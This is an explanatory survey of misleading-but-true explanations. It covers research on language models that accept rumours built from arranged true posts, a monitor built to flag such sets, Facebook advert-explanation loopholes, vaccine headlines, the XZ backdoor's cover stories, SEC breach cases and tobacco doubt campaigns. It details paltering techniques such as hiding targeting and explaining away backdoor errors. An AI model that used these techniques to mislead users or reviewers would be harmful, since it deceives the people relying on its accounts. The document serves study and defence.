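Adding more readers didn't solve the problem. When five runs of a model voted on each rumour, the majority still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When Hu and colleagues gave the posts and all five reports to another model acting as a judge, it accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent. All five readers had seen the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence. They were in the same position as the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, who treated a propagandist's selection as a fair sample.

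The readers were all models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small, and the judge was a small open model. The results don't show how current models would do, and they aren't direct evidence about people, who might be more or less suspicious of the posts.

### Asking whether any single post supports the claim

Hu and colleagues first looked for the posts that influenced the readers most. Across six open models, deleting the most influential post reversed a decision to accept the rumour in an average of 15.5 per cent of sets of posts, compared with 4.8 per cent for a randomly chosen post. But influence alone can't identify a misleading post, because posts that properly established a claim produced similar patterns of influence in artificial worlds where the researchers knew every fact.

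They therefore built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. An official closure notice would establish that an airport has closed, but reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals wouldn't. The same check on the lender's letter would find no sentence stating that an income of 30,000 is enough to get the loan. The monitor gives a warning when the posts strongly promote a claim but none of them establishes it.

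The monitor flagged 91.1 per cent of the arranged sets of posts and only 4.4 per cent of ordinary chronological reports about the same events. It did worse when Hu and colleagues used the same method to arrange posts around true claims, finding an establishing post in only 38.8 per cent of cases. It would probably have warned about most of the others, even though the claims were true.

The researchers then tested whether the warnings helped four models judge 158 rumours and 80 true claims. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or didn't accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with invented ones.

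The warning alone doesn't explain these gains, because models with the monitor could also answer "uncertain", a new option that counted as not accepting the claim. Since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a model that never accepted a claim would have been right 66 per cent of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3 and 76.8 per cent on the version with invented names, and each did worse with real names. Much of the improvement could therefore come from greater caution about every claim, with only a modest gain in telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

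The monitor's question is also too strict for conclusions that need more than one source. Two posts giving a plane's altitude at different times can together show that it was falling quickly, though neither does alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check how several posts combine. It would have to tell whether an inference drawn from two true reports is sound. The reader of the Charlie Hebdo posts made an unsound one by inferring an order of casualties from reports of an officer's presence and death.

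## Observations of explanations and news on large platforms

In the tests described so far, researchers decided what people or language models would read. Researchers have also studied the explanations and news that large platforms show to the public. These are real adverts and headlines, but researchers can rarely find out why someone chose a statement or what its readers came to believe.

### One reason for each advert

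Facebook puts a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" on its adverts. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), tested the explanations it displays. They wrote a browser extension that recorded 26,173 adverts shown to 35 volunteers, along with the explanations for those adverts. The volunteers were recruited from the researchers' co-workers and families.

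The researchers couldn't tell from those records whether an explanation was complete, because they didn't know whom each advertiser had asked to reach. So they bought 135 campaigns of holiday adverts themselves, aimed them at groups that included their volunteers, and compared the explanations with the targeting they had chosen. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one volunteer.

Most explanations had two parts. The first began with "One reason you're seeing this ad" and gave something the advertiser had asked for, such as an interest in electronic music. The second was a notice that there might be other reasons, such as the advertiser wanting to reach people of a certain age in a certain place.

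Andreou and colleagues ran 79 Facebook advertising campaigns that each required people to have two or three attributes. The first part of Facebook's explanation never included more than one of these attributes, although everyone who saw the adverts had them all.

When the attributes were of the same kind, the explanation always gave the most common one. For example, the explanation for an advert aimed at people interested in both photography (659 million users) and video games (915 million) mentioned video games. When the attributes were of different kinds, demographic attributes took priority, followed by interests, then presence on a contact list that the advertiser had uploaded, and finally behaviour. The researchers tested some combinations only once or twice, and they say their results suggest these rules but do not prove them.

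An advertiser who knew the rules could exploit them. Suppose a company that sells high-interest loans wants to reach people interested in gambling. It also requires an interest in video games, which is far more common. A gambler who asks why the advert appeared learns that the company wants to reach people interested in video games. That is true, but the gambler can't tell that the company was looking for gamblers. The added requirement excludes few gamblers if most of those on Facebook also like video games.

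Andreou and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could use an even more common attribute, such as having Facebook on a mobile device, which covered about 2 billion people. But by their own results, this might not hide much, because it appears to be a behaviour attribute and so would displace only other behaviour attributes. A common demographic attribute would work better, because it could displace attributes of any type.

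Because Facebook's explanations gave behaviour attributes low priority, some sensitive targeting was easy to hide. These attributes included "multicultural affinity", Facebook's estimate of which ethnic culture a user's activity resembled. If an advertiser combined this with any interest, the explanation would probably have included only the interest.

Exclusions were even better hidden. None of the 26,173 explanations listed a group that the advertiser had excluded, and when the researchers ran three campaigns with exclusions, the explanations did not mention those exclusions either. The news organisation ProPublica had already shown that advertisers could exclude people by race from housing adverts, which is illegal in the United States. The excluded people would never see the advert, and the explanation given to people who did see it would not mention the exclusion.

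In the loan example, the explanation is curated in the strict sense. The phrase "one reason" implies that there are others, but many people would take the reason given to be the important one. The loan company wouldn't have to write the innocent explanation because Facebook would generate it automatically, and a user who distrusted the company might still trust Facebook.

Some explanations came closer to being false. In 65 campaigns, Andreou and colleagues chose no location, yet every explanation suggested that they might want to reach people living in or near the place where the user was. They classify these explanations as misleading rather than incorrect because each presented location only as a possible reason. They don't think Facebook did this on purpose, and suspect that its software filled in the missing location with the user's current one.

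Other omissions were deliberate. Data brokers, companies that gather information from shops, public records and other sources, supplied 45 per cent of the attributes that Facebook offered American advertisers, including estimates of people's net worth. If an advertiser used one of these, the explanation named the broker but not the attribute. Facebook also left the brokers' data off the page where users could see what it had inferred about them, on the grounds that it hadn't collected the data itself.

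Thirty-five volunteers are too few to represent Facebook's users, but one counterexample is enough to prove that explanations can be incomplete. The study can't show how often real advertisers hid part of their targeting, because the researchers knew all the targeting only for their own adverts. They also didn't ask the volunteers what they had inferred from the explanations.

### When software chooses the audience

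Facebook's owner, Meta, has since added to its advert explanations. Meta's *Understand Why You’re Seeing Certain Ads* (2019) announced that users would be able to see which business had uploaded a list containing their details, and which advertisers had used that list to reach them in the past 90 days. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (2023) introduced a redesign that also explains how a user's activity on and off Meta's services informs the machine learning models that help select adverts.

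Advertisers have also begun using Advantage+, an option that lets them leave the choice of audience largely to Meta's software, which uses data on people's browsing, purchases and reactions to earlier adverts. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) examined the contents of the explanations after this change. In early 2024 they collected 3,868 adverts from 201 people, along with the advertiser's choices listed in each explanation.

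The clearest results concern adverts for things available only in one area, such as homes for sale or local events. For 67 per cent of these, the explanation gave only generic details, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach people aged 18 or over whose main location was the United States. Such details do little to explain why an advert for a flat in someone's town reached them rather than any other American adult.

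Castleman and Korolova couldn't see which advertisers had used Advantage+, so they can't be sure it was the reason. If it was, these explanations may have been complete by the standard of the 2018 experiments, since the advertiser may have chosen only age and country. An advertiser in 2018 had to add a trivial attribute to hide the real one. When software picks the audience, all of the advertiser's choices may be trivial, so the explanation can be uninformative even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

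Meta also offers a "See less" setting for certain topics. It promises users that they will get fewer adverts about the topic and that advertisers can't target them by their interest in it. The promise about targeting could be strictly true and still mislead, because Meta's software can choose the same people without any instruction from the advertiser. Castleman and Korolova had 74 participants use the setting for either parenting or weight control:

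| Share of adverts related to the topic | Before | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The shares could rise because the researchers asked people who had seen no adverts on their topic to visit relevant websites. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective. But people who used it did better on both topics, so it may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to confirm.

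In June 2026, Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced that the company would use information from other businesses to personalise people's feeds and AI responses as well as their adverts. Meta is expanding one privacy setting to cover this and discontinuing another. The announcement doesn't hide the change, because it describes the new use of the data before it says "We're not collecting any new data as part of this update." On its own, that sentence could leave a reader thinking that nothing important had changed.

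Meta's explanations and the way audiences are chosen have changed so much since 2018 that the early experiments can't show how completely Meta now lists an advertiser's choices. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give users meaningful information, accessible directly from the advert, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. This requirement covers more than the advertiser's choices, so an explanation listing only age and country would probably fall short if software had picked the audience from browsing records. But the Act doesn't define "main", so platforms have some of the freedom that lenders have when they choose which reasons to give for a refusal.

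The Act also bans adverts targeted through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, health or religion. It requires the largest platforms, including Facebook, to keep a public archive of their adverts. For adverts aimed at particular groups, the archive must include the main targeting parameters, including any used to exclude people. A researcher could therefore search the archive for exclusions like those missing from the explanations in 2018.

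### Vaccine stories on Facebook

An advert's explanation reaches only the people who click on it. News headlines reach far more, and Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated in the journal *Science* how much they affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They combined survey experiments with Facebook's records of how many people had seen each link. VaccineNation, a website about vaccination, and MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describe the method:

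1. In one experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated before and after. A single piece of misinformation lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on average.
2. Another experiment, with 10,122 Americans, used the same procedure for 90 widely shared articles about vaccines.
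3. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only one that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.
4. The researchers used further ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links to stories from the first three months of 2021, when the vaccine was new.
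5. They weighted each predicted effect by the number of views the link had received, and averaged the total over Facebook's 233 million American users.

False headlines did more harm than others on average. But once the researchers controlled for how harmful a headline made the vaccine seem, whether it was false no longer made a significant difference. An accurate headline could therefore do as much damage as a false one if it was equally alarming.

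CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the main estimates:

| | Links flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged links sceptical of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per view | Greater | Smaller |
| Number of views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions per user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

The flagged links had so little effect overall because they were rarely viewed. They received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about one for every 27 people. If each view lowered intentions by the 1.5 points measured in the first experiment, the average fall across all users would be roughly 0.06 points, close to the published estimate.

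One unflagged story had six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that a government agency was investigating. The headline, which had 54.9 million views, according to MIT Sloan, was true but implied that the vaccine was to blame. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read that far. With so many views, the headline needed to lower intentions to get vaccinated by only about 0.2 points per view to match the total effect of the flagged links.

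Coincidences like this are inevitable when enough people get a vaccine. Suppose 10 million people are vaccinated, from a group in which 2 in every 1,000 die each year. Even if the vaccine is harmless, about 770 of them will die within two weeks of receiving it. An editor could report each of those deaths accurately and still give readers the impression that the vaccine is dangerous.

The estimates compare flagged stories with unflagged ones, which aren't the same as false and true stories. Fact-checkers had judged some of the flagged links to be out of context or a mixture of true and false. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) calls the unflagged stories "accurate", and quotes Allen doing the same, but a story could go unflagged without anyone having checked it.

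Websites rated as having low credibility received 5.1 per cent of the views, compared with 0.3 per cent for flagged links, so much doubtful material probably escaped flagging. However, VaccineNation reports that almost all of the estimated effect came from unflagged stories on mainstream sites. Much of that effect probably came from accurate stories, but the study doesn't show how much.

The 46-fold difference also partly reflects Facebook's moderation. Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, so the 0.05 points measure the harm that remained after moderation. The flagged links could have done considerably more damage without it.

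The experiments measured what people intended, and some who said they would refuse the vaccine may have had it anyway. AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a press release from the publisher of *Science*, describes the estimate as one of vaccine uptake rather than intention. The researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine if they hadn't seen the sceptical stories. Since 2.3 per cent of 233 million is about 5.4 million, they must have already assumed that many changes of intention didn't affect whether people had the vaccine. Penn Engineering reports that Allen called the 3 million figure a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate.

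An effect measured in a survey just after people read a headline may also differ from the effect of scrolling past many headlines over three months. Later headlines might add little to the effect of earlier ones, or the effect might fade within days. Facebook's data covered only links, not photos, text posts or videos uploaded directly to the site, so people saw more sceptical material than the researchers could count.

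Lower intentions to get vaccinated don't prove that readers were misled, because an accurate report of a real side effect could reasonably make someone more cautious. To find out how much of the 2.28-point drop came from false beliefs, the researchers would have had to ask participants how dangerous they thought the vaccine was and compare their answers with the evidence. The study is strong evidence that sceptical stories can do more harm in total than flagged misinformation, but weaker evidence about curated explanations, because nobody showed that the newspapers meant to put people off vaccines.

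### The arithmetic behind a true headline

In November 2022, *The Washington Post* published an article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but it suggested that the vaccine no longer worked. Vaccinated people can be a majority of the dead even when the vaccine prevents most deaths.

Imagine a town of 100,000 people where COVID kills 5 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people and 1 in every 1,000 vaccinated people, so the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80 per cent. If 90,000 people are vaccinated, 90 of them die, along with 50 of the 10,000 who aren't. Vaccinated people then make up 64 per cent of the deaths. The result depends heavily on how many people have had the vaccine:

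| Vaccinated people in the town | Vaccinated deaths | Unvaccinated deaths | All deaths | Vaccinated share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 250 | 300 | 17% |
| 80,000 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| 90,000 | 90 | 50 | 140 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The vaccine is equally effective in every row. As more people get it, the number of deaths falls, but the headline figure becomes more alarming. If everyone were vaccinated, all the deaths would be among vaccinated people.

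Readers can't correct for this unless they know the *base rate*, the share of the population that is vaccinated. Adding it to the headline would have helped a lot, because "Vaccinated people are 90 per cent of the town and 64 per cent of its COVID deaths" makes the vaccine look useful. A fuller comparison would also account for age, because older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to die of COVID. The newspaper later changed the headline to "Covid is no longer mainly a pandemic of the unvaccinated. Here's why."

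### Accurate articles shared alongside false ones

A headline like this can help someone who wants to discredit vaccines, especially because it comes from a respected newspaper. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), Goel, Green and colleagues looked for signs that people use accurate reporting this way. They give the headline about COVID deaths as an example and state that users in their data shared it. But they also state that the data run from May 2018 to November 2021, and the article appeared a year after that period.

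Goel and colleagues used data from a panel of American Twitter users matched to voter records, about 450,000 of whom had shared the articles in the study. They classed an outlet as fake news if NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had judged that it regularly published false content. They then ranked mainstream articles by how often the same people also shared articles from those outlets, after allowing for each article's popularity. The top 1 per cent were the "co-shared" articles, which they compared with articles from the same mainstream outlets that fell outside the top 5 per cent.

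Software then reduced the sentences in each article to short statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". The researchers called a statement a potentially misleading narrative if it recurred in fake news or appeared in a claim that fact-checkers had rated false. Co-shared articles averaged 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 for the other articles.

A difference remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the political leanings of the people sharing each article, which could have explained it because right-leaning articles contained more of these narratives. The odds that a co-shared article contained such a narrative were still about 1.24 times the odds for other articles. If half of the other articles contained one, about 55 per cent of the co-shared articles would. The effect is small, and the background level of 0.58 narratives per article is high.

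A potentially misleading narrative isn't necessarily false. For example, "russian hack dnc" was one of the most frequent such narratives that appeared in co-shared articles but not in the comparison group, and the official investigation led by Robert Mueller concluded that Russians did hack the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The software also processes one sentence at a time, so it would count a false claim even if the next sentence refuted it. The averages therefore show that co-shared articles overlap more with fake news in subject matter, but not that they are more misleading.

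One article that Goel and colleagues examined, from *The Hill*, had the headline "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". A reader could easily infer that vaccinated people were the main cause of the spread, but the article said only that they might still be able to catch and transmit the virus. As in the experiment with misleading headlines described earlier, the article supplied context that the headline left out.

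Other articles became misleading when people shared them at a different time. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported that faulty postal ballots could affect elections. People later shared the article to support claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An August 2020 article in *The Washington Post* described a plot involving postal ballots in the election of 1864. Of the newspaper's 99 articles on postal voting or voter fraud in the data, people who had also shared fake news on the subject shared this one the most.

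Some of the people sharing these articles added false claims of their own. One posted an old report about a polio vaccine and commented that vaccinated people had caused the new COVID variants. The report was accurate, but the false comment meant that the post as a whole wasn't a curated explanation. The main analysis covered only the articles, so it doesn't measure how many posts added false claims.

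Goel and colleagues suggest that users "strategically repurpose" mainstream news, but their data can't show that the sharing is strategic. Someone worried about vaccines may sincerely believe a false article and a misleading headline, and share both as a warning. Someone else may share everything they see on the subject. The researchers didn't repeat their comparison within single topics, so part of the difference may arise because people who share fake news prefer certain subjects.

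The researchers checked whether people were sharing the articles to criticise them. Of 100 posts by people who had shared at least five fake news articles, only three clearly did so. This makes it more likely that people shared the articles approvingly, but someone who sincerely believed a misleading headline would do that too. Even the wording of a post may not show whether the person was paltering or had been fooled. One person who shared an article about vaccinated people spreading the virus added, "THAT IS LITERALLY THE HEADLINE", which either kind of person might well write.

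## Cases of hidden attacks and delayed responses

Software archives, enforcement orders and internal memos sometimes reveal what the person giving an explanation knew at the time, which data from Facebook or Twitter can't. Documented cases can therefore prove that people use true statements to hide an attack or delay a response, and show how they do it. They can't show how often this happens, because successful concealment leaves no case to study. They also can't show how soon people would have acted if given an honest explanation.

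### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in many versions of Linux. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released a version containing a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a computer. It would have let the attacker run commands on several widely used Linux systems without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes more than two years of preparation, during which Jia Tan went from submitting small improvements to maintaining the project alongside Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer.

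Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one and marked most of them "OK" on the Tukaani project's website. These changes fixed real bugs, improved the documentation and, at Collin's request, reworked part of the decompression code. So people who accepted Jia Tan's reasons for a change were usually right to.

The exceptions were changes that helped the attack or dealt with its side effects. Jia Tan gave all but the first of these reasons, which came from someone calling themselves Hans Jansen:

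| Date | Reason given | Was it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A mechanism called ifunc lets XZ pick a faster routine | Plausible, but the backdoor later relied on ifunc |
| July 2023 | Ifunc clashes with a testing tool, so test versions should leave it out | Yes |
| February 2024 | The check for a security feature needs fixing | The need was real, but the "fix" disabled the feature |
| 5 March 2024 | A compiler fault makes XZ crash | Yes |
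| 8 March 2024 | This change fixes the memory errors that users have reported | No |
| 9 March 2024 | New test files will be easier to reproduce | No, the new files altered the backdoor to stop the errors |

In July 2023, Jia Tan reduced the testing of XZ by Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds open-source programs huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. The change made OSS-Fuzz test XZ without ifunc, which chooses the best version of a routine for the computer's processor as a program starts up. Jia Tan's stated reason was that ifunc is incompatible with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors during such tests.

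Ifunc does clash with AddressSanitizer. The code that makes the choice runs before AddressSanitizer is ready, so the program can crash. GNOME's *Fix fp16 with asan* records the same problem in an unrelated project, and Kiss, in *Disable sanitizer's on ifunc resolvers*, changed a compiler to avoid it. Both fixes were narrower than Jia Tan's, exempting only the code that makes the choice. Jia Tan's reason justified doing something about the clash, but not leaving ifunc out of the tests altogether.

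A reviewer still had good grounds to accept the change. Anyone could check the reason given for it, Jia Tan was already XZ's contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, and switching off a troublesome feature is an ordinary workaround. XZ's use of ifunc wasn't odd either. On a Fedora Linux mailing list (2024), one developer said after the attack that ifunc was really uncommon in this kind of software. Another replied that it looked suspicious in hindsight but was "not generally suspicious" in a project that needs fast code for different processors.

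Jia Tan's motive for this change is less certain. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) suspected that the clash was "a convenient excuse" for keeping the backdoor out of the versions that OSS-Fuzz tested, but Cox says the change may have been innocuous on its own. The change also may not have hidden much. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), says in *xz backdoor* that the code that activated the backdoor was in the packaged releases but never in the project's public repository. OSS-Fuzz normally builds programs from the repository, so it would probably have missed the backdoor even with ifunc switched on.

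The change to the security feature is easier to judge, because the stated problem was real but the claim to have fixed it was false. The feature, Landlock, is a part of Linux that limits what a program can do, so an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. XZ has to check whether a computer supports Landlock. Collin confirms that people had already discussed the need to fix this check, so he was expecting the change. But the change contained a stray character that made the check fail every time, as Velvindron (2024) and others noticed after the attack.

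### Explaining away the errors

The first release with the backdoor caused two separate problems, and Jia Tan gave a true explanation for one and a false explanation for the other.

The first problem was that XZ crashed for some users of Gentoo, another version of Linux. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, reported this to the developers of the compiler GCC in *xz-utils segfaults when built with -fprofile-generate* (2024). Jia Tan helped by reducing the crash to a short test program, and James thanked them. The fault was in the compiler. After the attack became public, someone asked in the same thread whether the backdoor had caused the crash, and a GCC developer replied that the fault was unrelated and still needed fixing. James's note in *app-arch/xz-utils* (2024) shows that he had written a workaround for Gentoo a day before Jia Tan's fix appeared in XZ, so the diagnosis didn't depend on trusting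 Jia Tan.

The second problem did come from the backdoor. On 4 March, users of Red Hat's versions of Linux began seeing errors from Valgrind, a program that checks how other programs use memory. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". The next day Jia Tan replaced two test files, saying that the originals had used random numbers from their own computer and that the new ones used a fixed starting point to make them easier to reproduce. The files actually contained the attack code, and replacing them stopped the errors.

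A reviewer had several reasons to believe the false explanation. Both problems had appeared after the same release and involved code that runs as XZ starts up. Jia Tan had just diagnosed the first one correctly and in public, so a reviewer could naturally assume that the second had an equally innocent cause. The true explanation made the false one more credible, though nothing in the true one was misleading.

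Jia Tan also used true statements by other people. A note in the folder of test files, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of the files had been made by hand and so had no readable source code. This was accurate, and common for this kind of software, but it meant that nobody would expect to read a new file. In January 2024, Collin remarked on a compression setting, which gave Jia Tan what Collin's review calls "a good excuse" to update part of the backdoor.

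The attack ended because the developer Andres Freund looked into odd symptoms on his own computer, including slow logins and Valgrind errors. He told Debian and other Linux distributions privately on 28 March and went public the next day. In the announcement, which Delalande (2024) quotes, Freund wrote that Jia Tan's account might have been hacked, but he thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the "fixes" on various mailing lists, in explanations that had helped to hide the backdoor.

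Freund sent his private warning 24 days after the first Valgrind reports and 20 days after the supposed fix. The false explanation could therefore have delayed discovery by at most 20 days, and perhaps by much less, since nobody knows whether the people who saw the errors would otherwise have found a well-hidden backdoor in that time. Once the backdoor was known, the response was very quick. Debian withdrew the affected version on the day Freund got in touch, one day after adopting the second backdoored release.

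Collin, the packagers who distributed XZ and the users who reported errors were all misled, but the true explanations were not the only cause. Jia Tan also told outright lies and had help from apparently invented people. In 2022, two of them complained about how slowly Collin was accepting changes and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin admitted he was slow, but one of the complaints came only three days after Jia Tan submitted the change it concerned.

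### Company accounts of breaches

In 2020, hackers broke into many organisations through Orion, a network-management program made by the company SolarWinds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, charged four technology companies in October 2024 with playing down what the hackers had done to them. The table summarises the SEC's press release, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reposted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*:

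| Company | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had already taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Intrusions were a risk, in general terms | It knew of an intrusion into its own systems | $995,000 |
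| Mimecast | An account of the attack | What kind of code the hackers had stolen, and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

Avaya's statement is the closest to a curated explanation. The hackers had read a limited number of emails, as it said, but an investor would reasonably infer that they had read nothing else. Unisys, which had just had two breaches, relied on a different implication. "We could suffer a breach" is true of any company, but readers normally take "could" to mean that it hasn't happened yet. The SEC had objected to the same wording before. Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025) describes the SEC's 2021 settlement with the publisher Pearson, whose filing said that a data privacy incident "could result" in a major breach when Pearson already knew of one.

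The SEC accused all four companies of negligence, so the settlements don't establish that anyone chose the wording to mislead. The companies paid without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and some told The Record that they disagreed with them. Unlike the invented company earlier, which found no evidence because it hadn't looked, Check Point said that it had investigated and found no evidence that the hackers had accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information. If Check Point was right, its general wording left out an intrusion that did little harm.

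Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the settlements, arguing that their colleagues were judging the companies in hindsight and penalising them for leaving out details that wouldn't have mattered to investors. The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. An investor could easily do without a count of stolen passwords if the company had described the theft clearly, but would surely want to know whether a breach was hypothetical or had already happened.

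Disclosure could take years. Check Point learned of the intrusion in 2020, and the filing it cited in its defence dates from December 2023. But a delay in telling investors isn't the same as a delay in their response. The SEC didn't have to show that anyone would have sold their shares sooner, or that any customer would have taken precautions.

### The law on half-truths

When the SEC announced the settlements, one of its officials said that American securities law prohibits "half-truths", including in the risk sections of company reports, The Record reported. The Supreme Court had defined the term six months earlier, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

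A subsidiary of Macquarie stored fuel oil, including a type that typically contained almost 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had shrunk. Its share price fell 41 per cent, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

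The court had to interpret SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans false statements and the omission of facts needed to make "statements made" not misleading. It distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A *pure omission* occurs when someone says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. A *half-truth* is a statement that is true "only so far as it goes" and leaves out a critical qualification. The court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake, who makes a pure omission by not mentioning it and tells a half-truth by saying they had dessert.

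The justices decided unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Macquarie may have had a separate duty to report a trend that threatened its revenue, but investors can't sue under this rule for a breach of that duty unless the omission made one of the company's statements misleading. The court sent the case back to the lower courts.

Most palters about important facts would count as half-truths, but paltering is deliberate, while a company can tell a half-truth by accident. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The SEC can use other provisions that require only negligence, as it did against the four companies.

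The ruling makes silence safer than a partial account in one respect. If Avaya had said nothing about the hack, its investors would have had no statement to call misleading. The court answered this objection by saying that the SEC can still punish companies for breaking its disclosure requirements. Since 2023, those requirements have included reporting a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

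It is unclear how willing the SEC is to bring such cases. It had also sued SolarWinds and the company's head of security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of that case, including the claims about SolarWinds' risk warnings and its first announcements after the attack, but let the SEC continue with claims that a statement about security on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The claims alleging an outright falsehood therefore survived longer than those alleging incomplete warnings. No court tested the SEC's view of the other four companies, because they all settled.

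### Tobacco and the use of genuine research

The XZ backdoor stayed hidden for about a month and the breach disclosures took a few years, but the tobacco industry tried to delay a response for decades. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, which historians including Allan Brandt and Robert Proctor have used to reconstruct the campaign.

In December 1953, after researchers had produced cancer in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a reply. It appeared in hundreds of newspapers the following month under the title "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It made several claims:

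- Research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer. This was true, and remains so.
- The authorities didn't agree on the cause. This was defensible in 1954, when some eminent scientists still had doubts, but it became less so every year.
- There was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes. This depended on what counted as proof, which the statement didn't define.
- The companies believed that their products were not injurious to health. This is hard to accept as sincere, at least for R. J. Reynolds, where a chemist had reviewed the research in early 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

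The statement also announced a research committee, which funded real scientists for more than 40 years. Much of the money paid for work on other possible influences on disease, such as heredity, viruses and stress. Many of the results were sound, and the industry could quote them accurately whenever someone blamed cigarettes. In 1954 the committee also sent more than 170,000 doctors a booklet of quotations from scientists who doubted the link. Weatherall and colleagues later modelled this kind of selective sharing, but their propagandist only chooses which results to pass on, while the industry also paid for research.

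The evidence of intent is unusually good. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". Three years later, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the industry's approach over nearly 20 years as a "holding strategy" that involved "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". That is close to a definition of paltering, and a holding strategy is meant to delay. Panzer thought it was no longer enough and wanted to give the industry's supporters "ready-made credible alternatives" to the view that smoking caused disease, such as the idea that the kind of people who smoked were also the kind who fell ill.

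The tobacco companies did repeatedly deny the charge. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had committed fraud for decades, including by making false statements about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke. Genuine research was only part of their campaign, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the lies, advertising and lobbying.

The industry may have delayed regulation for a long time. Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965, and it didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009, 55 years after the "Frank Statement". But governments earned tax from cigarettes, tobacco-growing states had influential politicians, and millions of voters were addicted, so regulation might have been slow even if the industry had been honest. The public reacted faster than Congress did. Cigarette sales per American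 adult peaked in 1963 and began to fall after the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The report reviewed thousands of studies together, which made a few selected exceptions much less persuasive.

### Security analysts

When a company is under attack, the security analysts who read alerts and decide which to pursue matter most to the response. Many now work from summaries or explanations written by AI systems. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how long an accurate but incomplete alert, summary or AI explanation delays them. Language models have been found to accept rumours built from true posts, which gives some reason to worry about automated summaries, but those posts were about news events, and nobody measured response times.

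The XZ case can't fill the gap because there was no comparison group of users who saw the same errors without Jia Tan's explanation. Researchers could create one in an experiment by showing analysts a slow network from which an intruder is copying files. One group would get a genuine notice about that night's maintenance, as in the example at the beginning, another would get no explanation, and a third would get the notice and a record of how much traffic the maintenance normally creates. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to disconnect the affected computers, to separate the delay caused by the notice from the delay caused by the ordinary difficulty of spotting an intruder.

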